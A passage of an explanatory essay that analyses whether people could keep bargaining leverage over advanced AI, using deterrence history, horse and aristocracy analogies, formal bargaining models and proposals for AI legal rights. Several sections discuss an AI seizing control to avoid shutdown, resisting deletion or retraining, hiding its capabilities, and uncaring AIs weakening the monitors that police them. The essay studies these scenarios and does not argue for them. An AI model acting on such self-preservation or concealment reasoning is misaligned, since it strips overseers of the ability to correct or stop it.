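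Rehman argues that governments would not know when a rival had crossed the threshold. In 1949, aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over. Rehman expects there to be no similar way to detect superintelligence. Governments would probably recognize it slowly, with people disagreeing about whether it had arrived.

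AI's effects might also be slower than those of the bomb. Everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, but electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economy. Slower effects could give people longer to respond, but the change could also be so gradual that no single moment seems to call for a response.

Another of Rehman's objections is that private companies lead AI development, and some publish their models for anyone to use, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes in isolation. Rehman also argues that nuclear weapons have no alignment problem. Nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Rehman worries, too, that feeding false data to an AI linked to nuclear weapons could damage the features that keep it aligned. Some of the sabotage that MAIM relies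 on could carry a similar risk.

Scholars disagree about how AI will affect deterrence between states. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear that superintelligent AI could tempt states into preventive strikes with the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. Geist argues that AI may improve military deception, so that nuclear forces remain hard to find and deterrence holds. Rehman similarly expects AI to help both those who hide weapons and those who look for them, and to speed up and distort deterrence without ending it.

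This is moderately good news about relations between nuclear powers. It has much less bearing on relations between people and AI, because Geist and Rehman mainly discuss AI as something that states use against each other. If the AI were itself the adversary, alignment would become central, because it would determine whether the AI wanted anything that people could threaten.

### What a balance would require

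For a similar balance to hold, people would need a way to hurt the AI that it could not remove first, and the harm they could do would have to grow as the AI did. Carrying out the threat would have to be less bad for people than giving in. The AI would have to care about what it stood to lose, and if it consisted of many systems, they would have to be organised well enough that a decision to hold back would bind them all. It would also have to prefer leaving people alone to risking an attempt to disarm them.

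An AI with modest goals is the most likely to meet these requirements, because it would gain little from a war. People would also have the least need to deter it. If an AI wanted as many resources as possible, any balance would depend much more on how strong people's threats were.

Defence could partly replace retaliation as a deterrent, because an AI would gain less from attacking if people had protected their power grids, networks and other essential systems well. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about building such safeguards against a superintelligent AI. If they worked, they would also protect people from a hostile government or company using such an AI, and an AI would have less reason to see them as preparation for an attack.

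Delay would be riskier than it was in 1949. The United States built most of its nuclear deterrent after losing its monopoly, including all its submarine-launched ballistic missiles. It had time to do so because the Soviet Union was much poorer and took years to build a large arsenal. People who waited to prepare until they had lost leverage over AI might be competing with an economy that grew faster than their own.

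## Could people regain leverage over AI once it was lost?

People might regain leverage over AI by making it need them again or by finding new ways to harm its interests. An AI might also willingly give them some power over it, if its goals allowed. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why none of these things could ever happen.

### Three claims about permanence

Warnings about losing leverage often combine three claims: that people could not regain it, that they could not undo the harm that followed, and that the harm would be human extinction. Each claim needs its own evidence. AI might permanently stop needing people yet never hurt them. Or an AI might wrongly believe it could manage without people, kill everyone and then break down, making the deaths permanent even though its independence was temporary. Here, a change is irreversible if people cannot undo it soon enough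 to matter to them without making unbearable sacrifices.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His four premises are that people can build AI capable of this, that they will build it, that some of it will have the wrong goals, and that such AI will try to disempower people. He gives no reason in these premises why people could never recover. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, objected in a 2024 comment on the paper that "disempowerment" could mean anything from having a small share of the income in a very rich world to something far worse. Dung replied that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction.

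Sienicki and Sienicki define the possible outcomes more carefully. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of getting it back, though they may still be numerous and prosperous. A lapse ends people's ability to influence AI by withholding what it needs, but they might still direct it through laws, ownership or the AI's willingness to obey, so a lapse by itself is none of these outcomes.

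People could also lose control over some things and keep it over others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people who could no longer shut down an AI might still control much of what they care about, such as their food supply. If AI disrupted farming badly enough, they could also lose control of their food supply without any AI gaining that control.

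Sienicki and Sienicki would call a loss permanent only if somebody could explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. Showing that people have failed to recover by some date, or that recovery looks unlikely, is not enough. They also split the risk of a permanent outcome into two parts. The first is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that people fail to recover from it. If those chances were 10% and 20%, this part would be 2%. The second is the risk of a permanent outcome without any catastrophe, such as a slow transfer of decisions to AI. Emergency supplies and backup power stations would help people recover from a disaster but would do little about a slow transfer.

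### Industry that grows without people

One reason to expect the loss of leverage to be permanent is that AI's industry might outgrow anything people could build. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so a shortage of workers eventually limited how much extra machines could add to output. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, that limit would disappear, and factories could make the parts for more factories, power stations, chips and robots.

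In one of their examples, automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are assigned to do so, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. If people had a separate economy ten times as large, growing at 3% a year, the automated one would overtake it in a little over nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could be much faster, because a $100,000 robot that worked almost around the clock in place of workers on $50,000 a year could pay for itself in under six months. That estimate depends on the robots being very capable and on wages for such work staying high as robots multiply.

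Growth would also need materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar panels to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times the known and estimated deposits. They expect better mining technology to make up the difference by extracting copper from poorer ores. Even if it didn't, the AI economy could grow a great deal before it ran short of copper.

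This growth might lead to a later milestone that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, "supremacy" in AI production. She compares it to chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong computer. People's help in producing chips and power would not be worth the cost of their food and the trouble of working with them. Cotra thinks machines this capable would also beat people at any physical task with a measurable result, including war. If so, people could not regain leverage by offering their labour or using force.

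But this makes a lapse permanent only if people do not control the industry. If they owned the factories and the AI obeyed them, they could order it to leave some essential work to people, though growth would be slower. The argument from growth therefore assumes something about the goals of the AI or of whoever commands it.

### Lost skills and unusable machines

People might also lose the ability to run an economy by themselves. They already depend heavily on machines. Cotra estimates that if farmers had to work like medieval peasants, without tractors or other modern equipment, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Farmers can still operate that equipment, but people might be unable to operate equipment designed for specialised robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first general-purpose robots to be humanoid, because most equipment suits human hands. Later it would be more efficient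 to redesign the equipment around specialised robots.

A reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what the decline of work horses implies for human workers, points out that a horse may be less useful in a city today than in 1900, even though horses haven't changed. Engineers rebuilt the roads for cars, and there is nowhere to tie up a horse outside the supermarket. The reader likewise expects a person whose job is mostly communicating with colleagues to become less productive once 99% of those colleagues are AIs.

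Institutions can lose skills too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that react to one crisis after another, so economists who can forecast long-term risks leave. Once human capacity has fallen below a critical level, spending money on AI brings a better return than rebuilding that capacity, so the paper concludes that rational institutions will not rebuild it.

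This shows that recovery would be expensive and that institutions seeking the highest return would not pay for it, but not that it would be impossible. Governments already pay for armies and emergency stockpiles that they hope never to use, and they could pay people to keep practising essential skills on equipment they can run. This would be much easier before those skills lapse than after. Lee guesses that restarting chip plants without their experts could take decades, which suggests how long the delay might be if nobody had kept in practice.

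### Goals that persist by copying

A powerful AI might still help people recover if its goals changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how those goals might never change, which they call value lock-in. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy the texts exactly, but the people who interpreted them still changed their minds, grew old and died. A regime that relied on AI could save a copy of a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

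AI could also make promises impossible to withdraw. Two countries might build a treaty into their automated armies, and it could remain in force even if both came to regret it. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI-run institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is the best extended discussion of lock-in.

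For this to happen, the copies would have to stay accurate, and each generation of AI would have to resist changing the next. No rival with different goals could be allowed to grow strong enough to interfere. The institution would also have to apply its old goals, without reinterpreting them, to situations its founders never imagined. Barnett doubts anyone will have this much control over values. He notes that no civilisation has ever had much central control over its culture, and expects cultural and evolutionary forces to keep changing values even if AI systems are aligned.

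Of the three mechanisms, only lock-in could keep an AI from ever agreeing to help, so the case that leverage would be lost permanently depends on it most. Lock-in could equally protect people, because an AI whose fixed goals included letting people overrule it would preserve their influence long after it stopped needing them. Either way, the outcome would depend on the goals the AI had when they became fixed, which could happen well before it could maintain itself.

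### When it becomes too late

People could therefore lose their last chance to change the outcome before anything visible had gone wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people should plan around this point of no return, which he defines as the day when those trying to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He thinks it might come years before AI has political control of the world. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly says people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it".

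In the first of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has a superhuman AI that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of powerful positions. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments and AI companies no longer take warnings seriously.

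In the second and third examples, AI might still depend completely on people. Engineers could physically cut the power to every data centre, but nobody could get enough people to agree to it, so people would have leverage they couldn't use. The point of no return can therefore come before the lapse. It might also never come, if the AI's goals left people free to change course after it had stopped needing them.

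The speed of change would affect how much warning people got. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people would think and negotiate no faster than before. They calculate that at ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

Kokotajlo's argument is sound as a warning about when to act, but his examples are not equally hard to reverse. An unaligned AI that nobody can oppose could leave people with no alternatives. Political opposition and tribalism are easier to reverse, because a frightening accident or an election can change what voters will accept. It would also be hard to know that the time to act had passed. Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

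### New work and the lesson of the horse

Some economists doubt that people would ever stop being needed. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends his view that human-level AI would not make human labour worthless. Readers had objected that technology made horses' labour worthless.

For a long time, the history of horses supported the optimists. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and that competition from the railway had reduced them to one by 1833. But railways also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses took them the rest of the way because trains couldn't deliver to people's doors. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

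The internal combustion engine eventually did almost everything horses did. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to the US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

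The number of farm horses and mules fell slowly enough at first to be misleading. In 1915 a tractor company assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Based on Csorba's figures, the number of these animals fell by about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode treat the change as farmers replacing equipment and conclude that it was far faster than historians had generally thought.

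Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still usefully do whatever he is least bad at. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why this did not keep horses in work. A horse can plough one acre a day or move five ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough five acres or move fifty ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can move another ten ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but keeping the horse makes sense only if those ten ton-miles earn more than it costs to keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses still cost too much, partly because they also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

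The discussion below the essay uses a simple model to apply this to people. People working with machines produce some of the output, robots alone produce the rest, and investors put their money wherever it earns most. If workers receive two-thirds of the income from their work with machines, their wages hold steady only if the productivity of that work grows at least a third as fast as that of robots. If robots' productivity grows by 10% a year and that of people working with machines grows by 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year. If the latter grows by only 1%, wages fall by about 3.5% a year and halve in twenty years.

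New kinds of work could therefore keep people employed for a long time, especially if inventors concentrated on tools that help human workers. This is a good reason to expect people to lose their leverage later, but it gives little reason to expect them to regain it, because a machine that can do nearly every old job can probably do most new ones too. Most horses that still work do jobs that require a horse, such as racing and pony rides, and people would likewise keep jobs that customers wanted a human to do. A singer could still work for a human audience, for example, but that would give her no leverage over an AI that didn't want her performances.

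### Owners, voters and the fate of the aristocracy

Owning the companies and electing the governments might not keep people in charge. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares people in this position to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories, railways and canals needed enormous investment. Yet over the next 100 to 200 years, they went from ruling most societies to having little or no power, often without violence.

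Millidge gives several reasons. Wealth had meant farmland, but the highest returns now came from factories and mines. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms that nobody could identify in advance. Many of these firms started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never had to sell large stakes to the old rich. He expects an AI economy to create new kinds of wealth in the same way, perhaps including ownership of computing power and AI systems.

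One of his readers observed that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the aristocracy lost its power but kept much of its money. Others answered that this average counts only the survivors. Revolutions and land reforms took property from many noble families, and some nobles lost their lives.

Another reply to Millidge is that aligned AI, unlike the industrialists, would not work for itself. If people owned most of the capital and their AI systems were fully dedicated to enriching them, the new wealth would go to the human owners. This is a strong reply, but it means that owning capital would help people only if their AI systems were aligned.

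Votes have a similar weakness. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can replace labour, states and companies will no longer have an incentive to care about people. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, but an automated army and police force would remove that check. A right to vote might still be valuable, because officials and machines can follow a law without being forced to. But people would have to rely on them doing so, because they would have much less power to punish anyone who ignored the result of a vote.

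### An AI with no reason to attack

Barnett's main objection is about harm. Commenting on Dung's paper, he argues that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade, and that standard economic models predict this even when two sides care nothing for each other and one is much stronger. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, also from 2024, he writes that no single AI is likely to become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and buy what they want, which could leave people better off.

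A critic in the discussion of Dung's paper replied that these models predict peace only under certain conditions. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war and people think they have a 50% chance. Each side refuses any settlement worse than what it expects from fighting, so together they demand 149% of what is at stake. No peaceful division can satisfy both unless they expect the war to destroy at least about a third of it. Barnett answered that people misjudge their chances against each other too, yet most of the world is at peace most of the time. His critic thought misjudgements would be worse with AI, because there have been no wars between people and AI to learn from. People would also have to worry that a stronger AI might later break its promises.

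The critic also pointed out that societies have often dispossessed or killed groups that consumed a lot and produced little, such as landlords after communist takeovers. After losing their leverage, people might look like such a group to the AIs running the economy.

A contributor to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online debate, estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could spare people and still make itself almost perfectly safe from them, using less than a trillionth of its resources. Whether people lived would then depend on whether the AI had even a slight preference for them to live or die. The contributor is more worried about weaker AIs, which might kill many people while taking over because they had no gentler way to protect themselves.

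Barnett therefore gives good reasons to doubt that losing leverage must lead to extinction, especially if AI gains power through trade, but much less reason to think people would get their leverage back. An AI with no motive to attack people may also have no motive to depend on them again. This troubles Barnett less than it troubles most writers on the subject, because he is content for unaligned AIs to have some control of the future, much as he is for human children to have it.

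### What separated horses from aristocrats

Neither horses nor the aristocracy recovered their old position, but they fared very differently. Horses never had full leverage, because they could not threaten to stop work unless farmers treated them better. Their usefulness protected them only while farmers needed their work. A population can shrink a long way without much killing if owners stop breeding replacements, and at first slaughter was not the main cause of the horses' decline. Meat plants under federal inspection slaughtered 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940. By 1956 the share was almost half, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

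Aristocrats owned property, knew the law and could learn new trades, and some became industrialists. The people who overtook them were also human, needed the same food and shelter, and often wanted secure property rights for themselves. Protecting an aristocrat's estate helped protect a factory owner's mill. Where revolutionaries rejected property rights altogether, aristocrats lost this protection.

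People today own property and write the laws, as aristocrats did. But like horses, they may be replaced by something that can do nearly all their work and has different needs. An AI might value property rights as protection against other AIs, and people could benefit from that. It might also prefer rules that protected AI systems but not people. Factory owners would have found it harder to exclude landowners in this way, since the landowners were citizens of the same country.

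People also have an advantage that neither group had, because they are building their replacement and can try to shape its goals while it still needs them. The horses that still pull ploughs on Amish farms show how much this could matter. A reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* joked that, to a horse, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. Amish farmers could buy tractors, but their religious convictions lead them to keep horses. The horses' place is secure as long as those convictions last, but the horses cannot influence what the farmers believe.

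## How does people's bargaining position change as AI needs them less?

Unlike horses, people could negotiate with an AI that needed them, and refuse to help if the terms were bad. The terms they could get depend on how much each side would lose if people refused. Mohseni modeled these losses mathematically in November 2026. In the model, people can end up worse off than before AI existed, even if the AI never attacks them and still needs their help.

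### What bargaining guarantees

Each party to a negotiation has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose a weaver used to earn £600 a week, but because of new machines she could now get only £400 elsewhere. An employer who wants her has to offer at least £400. He doesn't have to offer £600, even if she considers that her normal wage. If he could also stop other firms from hiring her, he could hire her for less than £400.

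Mohseni points out that bargaining protects only people's disagreement point, which is what they would have if talks failed. That could be worse than their lives before AI, even without a war, since an AI could outbid them for land and energy. People may then accept a deal that also leaves them worse off than before AI. Many people hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other, and so both stay better off than they would be apart. Mohseni notes that this hope compares people's position with their lives before AI instead of with their disagreement point.

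In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share of the resources. If people get too little to keep working, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that. People's welfare is 1 − e^(−s·x), where x is their share and s measures how productive their resources are, so each extra bit of resources helps them less than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.632. AI raises s, so people need a smaller share to live as well as they did before.

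The example below uses Mohseni's formulas with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | productivity of resources in people's hands | 4 |
| θ | the AI's independence, from 0 (it produces nothing without people) to 1 (it loses nothing without them) | varies |
| x̄ | smallest share that keeps human labour and institutions working | 0.1 |
| x_h | share that leaves people as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
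| δ | fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.3 |
| γ | what the AI loses through people's retaliation if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce | 0 unless stated |

The value of x_h follows from the welfare formula. People are back at 0.632 when s·x equals 1, so x_h is 1/s, or 0.25.

### How much an uncaring AI would pay

An AI that cares nothing for people gives them resources only because their help makes it more productive. If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces a fraction θ of its full potential. If it gives people a share x large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x of its full potential. It gains from the trade only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never give people a share larger than 1 − θ.

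People need a share of 0.25 to be as well off as before, so trade can keep them at that level only while θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.85, the AI would give them a share of at most 0.15, which would leave them with a welfare of 0.451.

People could make up the difference with threats. If the AI also lost γ when talks failed, it would give people up to 1 − θ + γ. To restore their old level, γ would have to be above 0.10 at θ = 0.85, and above 0.25 if the AI no longer needed people at all. Mohseni does not count a relationship that rests on threats alone as mutually beneficial.

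The limit on trade does not depend on the AI's capability, because an AI that becomes ten times as capable gains ten times as much from people's help but can also produce ten times as much without them. Capability does matter for threats. Suppose people could do damage equal to 20% of the AI's potential output (γ = 0.20). If the AI doubled its potential and people could do no more damage than before, γ would fall to 0.10, which is no longer quite enough at θ = 0.85.

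AI could also help people by making them more productive. If s were 10, they would need only a tenth of the resources, and trade could protect them until θ reached 0.9. But at θ = 1, trade could not protect them however productive they were, because the AI would lose by giving them anything.

### Worse off while the AI still needs them

Even if the AI could afford to pay people enough, it might not have to. The outcome also depends on bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. The table shows people's welfare in the example, which was 0.632 before AI.

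| AI's independence (θ) | If the AI paid the most it would accept | With equal bargaining power | With all bargaining power on the AI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.442 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.442 |
| 0.75 | 0.632 | 0.542 | 0.442 |
| 0.85 | 0.451 | 0.447 | 0.442 |

With equal bargaining power, people fall below their old level when θ reaches about 0.62, well before the limit of 0.75.

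The last column shows how people's own dependence weakens them. At θ = 0 the AI would produce nothing without people, so they could ruin it by refusing to cooperate. But refusing would also cut their own welfare by 30% from its former level, to 0.442. They will therefore accept anything slightly better than that, and an AI with all the bargaining power offers no more, which amounts to about 15% of the resources. If people could refuse without losing any welfare, the same AI would have to leave them at 0.632. If they had lost the skills to run farms and hospitals without AI, refusing would hurt them more and they could get even less.

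While the AI needs human workers, it has a reason not to let them become too poor to work. If δ were 0.6, people's disagreement point would be only 0.253, but the AI would still give them the share x̄, which is worth 0.330. It would stop once θ passed 0.9, because it could then produce more alone.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In 62% of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but people and an AI that didn't care about them reached such a deal in only 37%. He attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but they show that keeping AI somewhat dependent on people might not be enough to protect people.

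### Why a stronger party's promises are hard to trust

People might try to protect themselves by agreeing on terms while the AI still needs them. But a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Political scientists call this the commitment problem and use it to explain wars. War destroys things both sides could have shared, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states fight anyway. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

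Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and people currently have a 70% chance of winning it. Fighting now would be worth 56% of the original total to people and 24% to the AI, so both would prefer a lasting split that gave people 60% and the AI 40%. But suppose people's chance of winning will soon drop to 20%. Fighting would then be worth only 16% to them, and the AI could insist on cutting their share to little more than that. If people expect this, they may fight now, even though both sides would have preferred the lasting split.

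Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war. A declining state may attack a rising one, either side may strike first when surprise is a big advantage, and states may fight over things that affect future strength, such as strategic territory. He adds that a state may choose to fight because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. People who had to maintain their ability to harm an increasingly powerful AI would face a similar calculation.

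Knowing more about the other side doesn't always help people reach a settlement. Powell notes that of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, even though fighters usually have a good understanding of their enemy's strength and tactics after a few years. In 1939, growing certainty about Hitler's aims made British leaders less willing to accommodate him. Better tests of an AI's abilities and goals would help people judge a deal with it, but would not make the AI keep the deal.

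### When people would halt

Mohseni applies this to a moment when people can still stop AI from becoming more capable and independent. Halting pauses development without withdrawing support, so people keep the AI they have and the terms they have agreed with it. They halt if they expect the next deal to be worse for them than the current one. If they would halt at given levels of AI independence, AI bargaining power and losses from failed talks, they would also halt if any of these were higher.

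In the example, suppose θ is now 0.5 and bargaining power is equal. People get about 30% of the resources and a welfare of 0.693. The next AI will be twice as capable and fully independent. If it kept the same split, people would be as well off as they are now and the AI would get twice as much. Both would prefer this to a halt. But an independent, uncaring AI would gain by keeping everything, which would reduce people's welfare to 0.442. People cannot rely on a promise to keep the same split, so they halt, and both sides lose what they could have gained.

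Mohseni works through his own example with 1,681 possible future states. With an uncaring AI, people halted in 65% of these states even though another deal would have been better for both sides. With an AI that cared moderately about people, this rose to 86%, because the AI gave them a better deal in the first period and they had more to lose. The problem went away only when the AI cared about people almost completely.

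People's power to shut an AI down can give it a reason to seize control. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) uses a simpler model, in which an AI can either accept a constant risk of shutdown or seize control at a one-off loss. If the risk is 1% per period and the AI values each period 1% less than the one before, seizing control is worthwhile unless the loss exceeds about 49 periods' worth of rewards. If the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, no stable peace is possible, because people who understood this would shut it down first. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which exaggerates the danger from an AI that could fail.

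Mohseni advises building ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition. A commitment made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and by then the AI might be able to outwit whoever enforced it. He also advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do.

### Giving AI legal rights

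The law might provide such a commitment. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. They aim to protect people, and their proposal does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it if it has goals the owner doesn't want. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma, using invented payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

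Punishment would not deter the AI in this situation, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to delete it would be hard to believe, because keeping it would require people to give something up, and they could change the law. A contract not to attack each other would not solve the problem either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

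Salib and Goldstein think ordinary contracts would work better. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each side gains 3 from every trade, after 1,667 trades it has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. Attacking would still make sense for a side that expected to be attacked, but legal rights could give both sides a reason to expect cooperation.

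There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But these groups could expect to remain useful to one another, and people may not remain useful to AI.

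The argument also works only if the AI is very patient. Salib and Goldstein don't account for later gains possibly counting for less than immediate ones, and write that doing so would generally just mean more trades. With their numbers, this is true only up to a point. If the AI valued each trade even 0.06% less than the one before, the total value of its trades would never exceed 5,000. A 0.06% chance after each trade that the AI would stop needing people would have the same effect on its expected gains. The argument would be less fragile if each trade brought larger gains.

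An AI that expected to outgrow people could do better still by trading until it was strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein recognise that property rights could help an AI become that strong. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Penalties would depend on how much the offence helped the AI to escape control, since an early step towards escape might do no immediate harm.

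### How long trade could last

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI of "moderate" power, which might win a war against people but would risk losing. They expect rights to make no difference if an AI could defeat people reliably and with little loss, and gained nothing from trading with them. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, partly because comparative advantage might still lead it to hire people for less valuable work.

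People's bargaining position depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and has too few chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, because people do not need its chips to live. But if it were short of energy, keeping people alive would use up what it needed most, and it would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by developing fusion power. But an AI can use energy to make more chips, so a shortage of chips might not protect people for long.

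Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what the AI produces. For trade to keep people as well off as they were before AI, what they add has to be worth more than the share they need. In the worked example, people who added a tenth of the AI's output could get at most a tenth of the resources, and their welfare would fall to about half its earlier level. Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before, while Salib and Goldstein ask whether the AI would prefer peace to war. An AI could have good reason to keep the peace at θ = 0.9 even as people became much poorer.

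Humans don't trade with ants mainly because people cannot explain what they want or hold ants to an agreement. Ants could clean pipes, drive away pests and find leaks for a little sugar, and nobody can force them to do this work. AI systems can already talk to people, so they could make use of whatever people still did well. This weakens the claim, which people sometimes make, that a far more capable AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants.

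But communication does not guarantee trade. People can teach dogs and horses to do jobs for rewards, yet they mostly own these animals, breed them to be more useful and, as with farm horses, replace them when machines are cheaper. An AI could replace human workers in the same way, however well they understood each other. The ant comparison is therefore a good reason to expect trade while AI depends on people, but it is little evidence of what would happen afterwards.

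### What the conclusion depends on

Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new jobs that only people could do kept appearing, θ might never get close to 1, and trade might keep protecting people. He also assumes that greater capability gives AI more bargaining power and makes failed talks worse for people.

Another assumption is that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning it always has a use for more resources. Trade can fail without this assumption, but it affects how much the AI would need to care about people once trade had failed. Mohseni measures this care on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power would have to score above 0.87 if its capability were 10, and above 0.998 if it were 1,000. The numbers depend on the units, but the required score keeps getting closer to 1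 as long as the AI's use for resources outgrows people's. If people became more productive as fast as the AI became more capable, the required score would level off below 1.

An AI with modest goals would need to care about people much less. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that such an AI has little reason to harm people who want only to consume. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and correction threatens its goals. The more effective their oversight is, the more the AI would have to care about them to accept that oversight.

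Most of the results also treat people as one party and AI as another. If several AIs competed for people's help, they would offer people more, but never more than 1 − θ. Competition could also favour AIs that kept more for themselves. Suppose caring AIs leave people a quarter of their resources, and monitors catch 60% of uncaring AIs and take half of what they have. The expected penalty is 30%, more than the 25% that caring AIs give away, so uncaring AIs die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the AI population, each uncaring AI weakens enforcement, and uncaring AIs take over once they make up more than one in six.

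Divisions between people could be just as damaging. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several groups, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, or several suppliers acting together, can hold out for more. Mohseni calculates that if 5% of people controlled such an input, perhaps chips, they would stay better off than before AI until θ passed 0.92, even without any goodwill from the AI. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI would have to score 0.81 for caring when θ was only 0.5, because he assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. Their welfare would then depend on how the people who controlled the chips treated them.

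## What would it cost people to withdraw their support from AI?

In the worked bargaining example, people who refused to cooperate with an AI lost 30% of the welfare they had before AI existed, but that figure was only an illustration. The actual loss would depend on what people cut off, how suddenly they did it, and how much of their work relied on AI by then. Nobody has withdrawn support from AI as a whole, so the evidence comes from a month-long ban, a few outages, a small experiment with volunteers, and an economy that lost another vital supply.

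### Four acts with different costs

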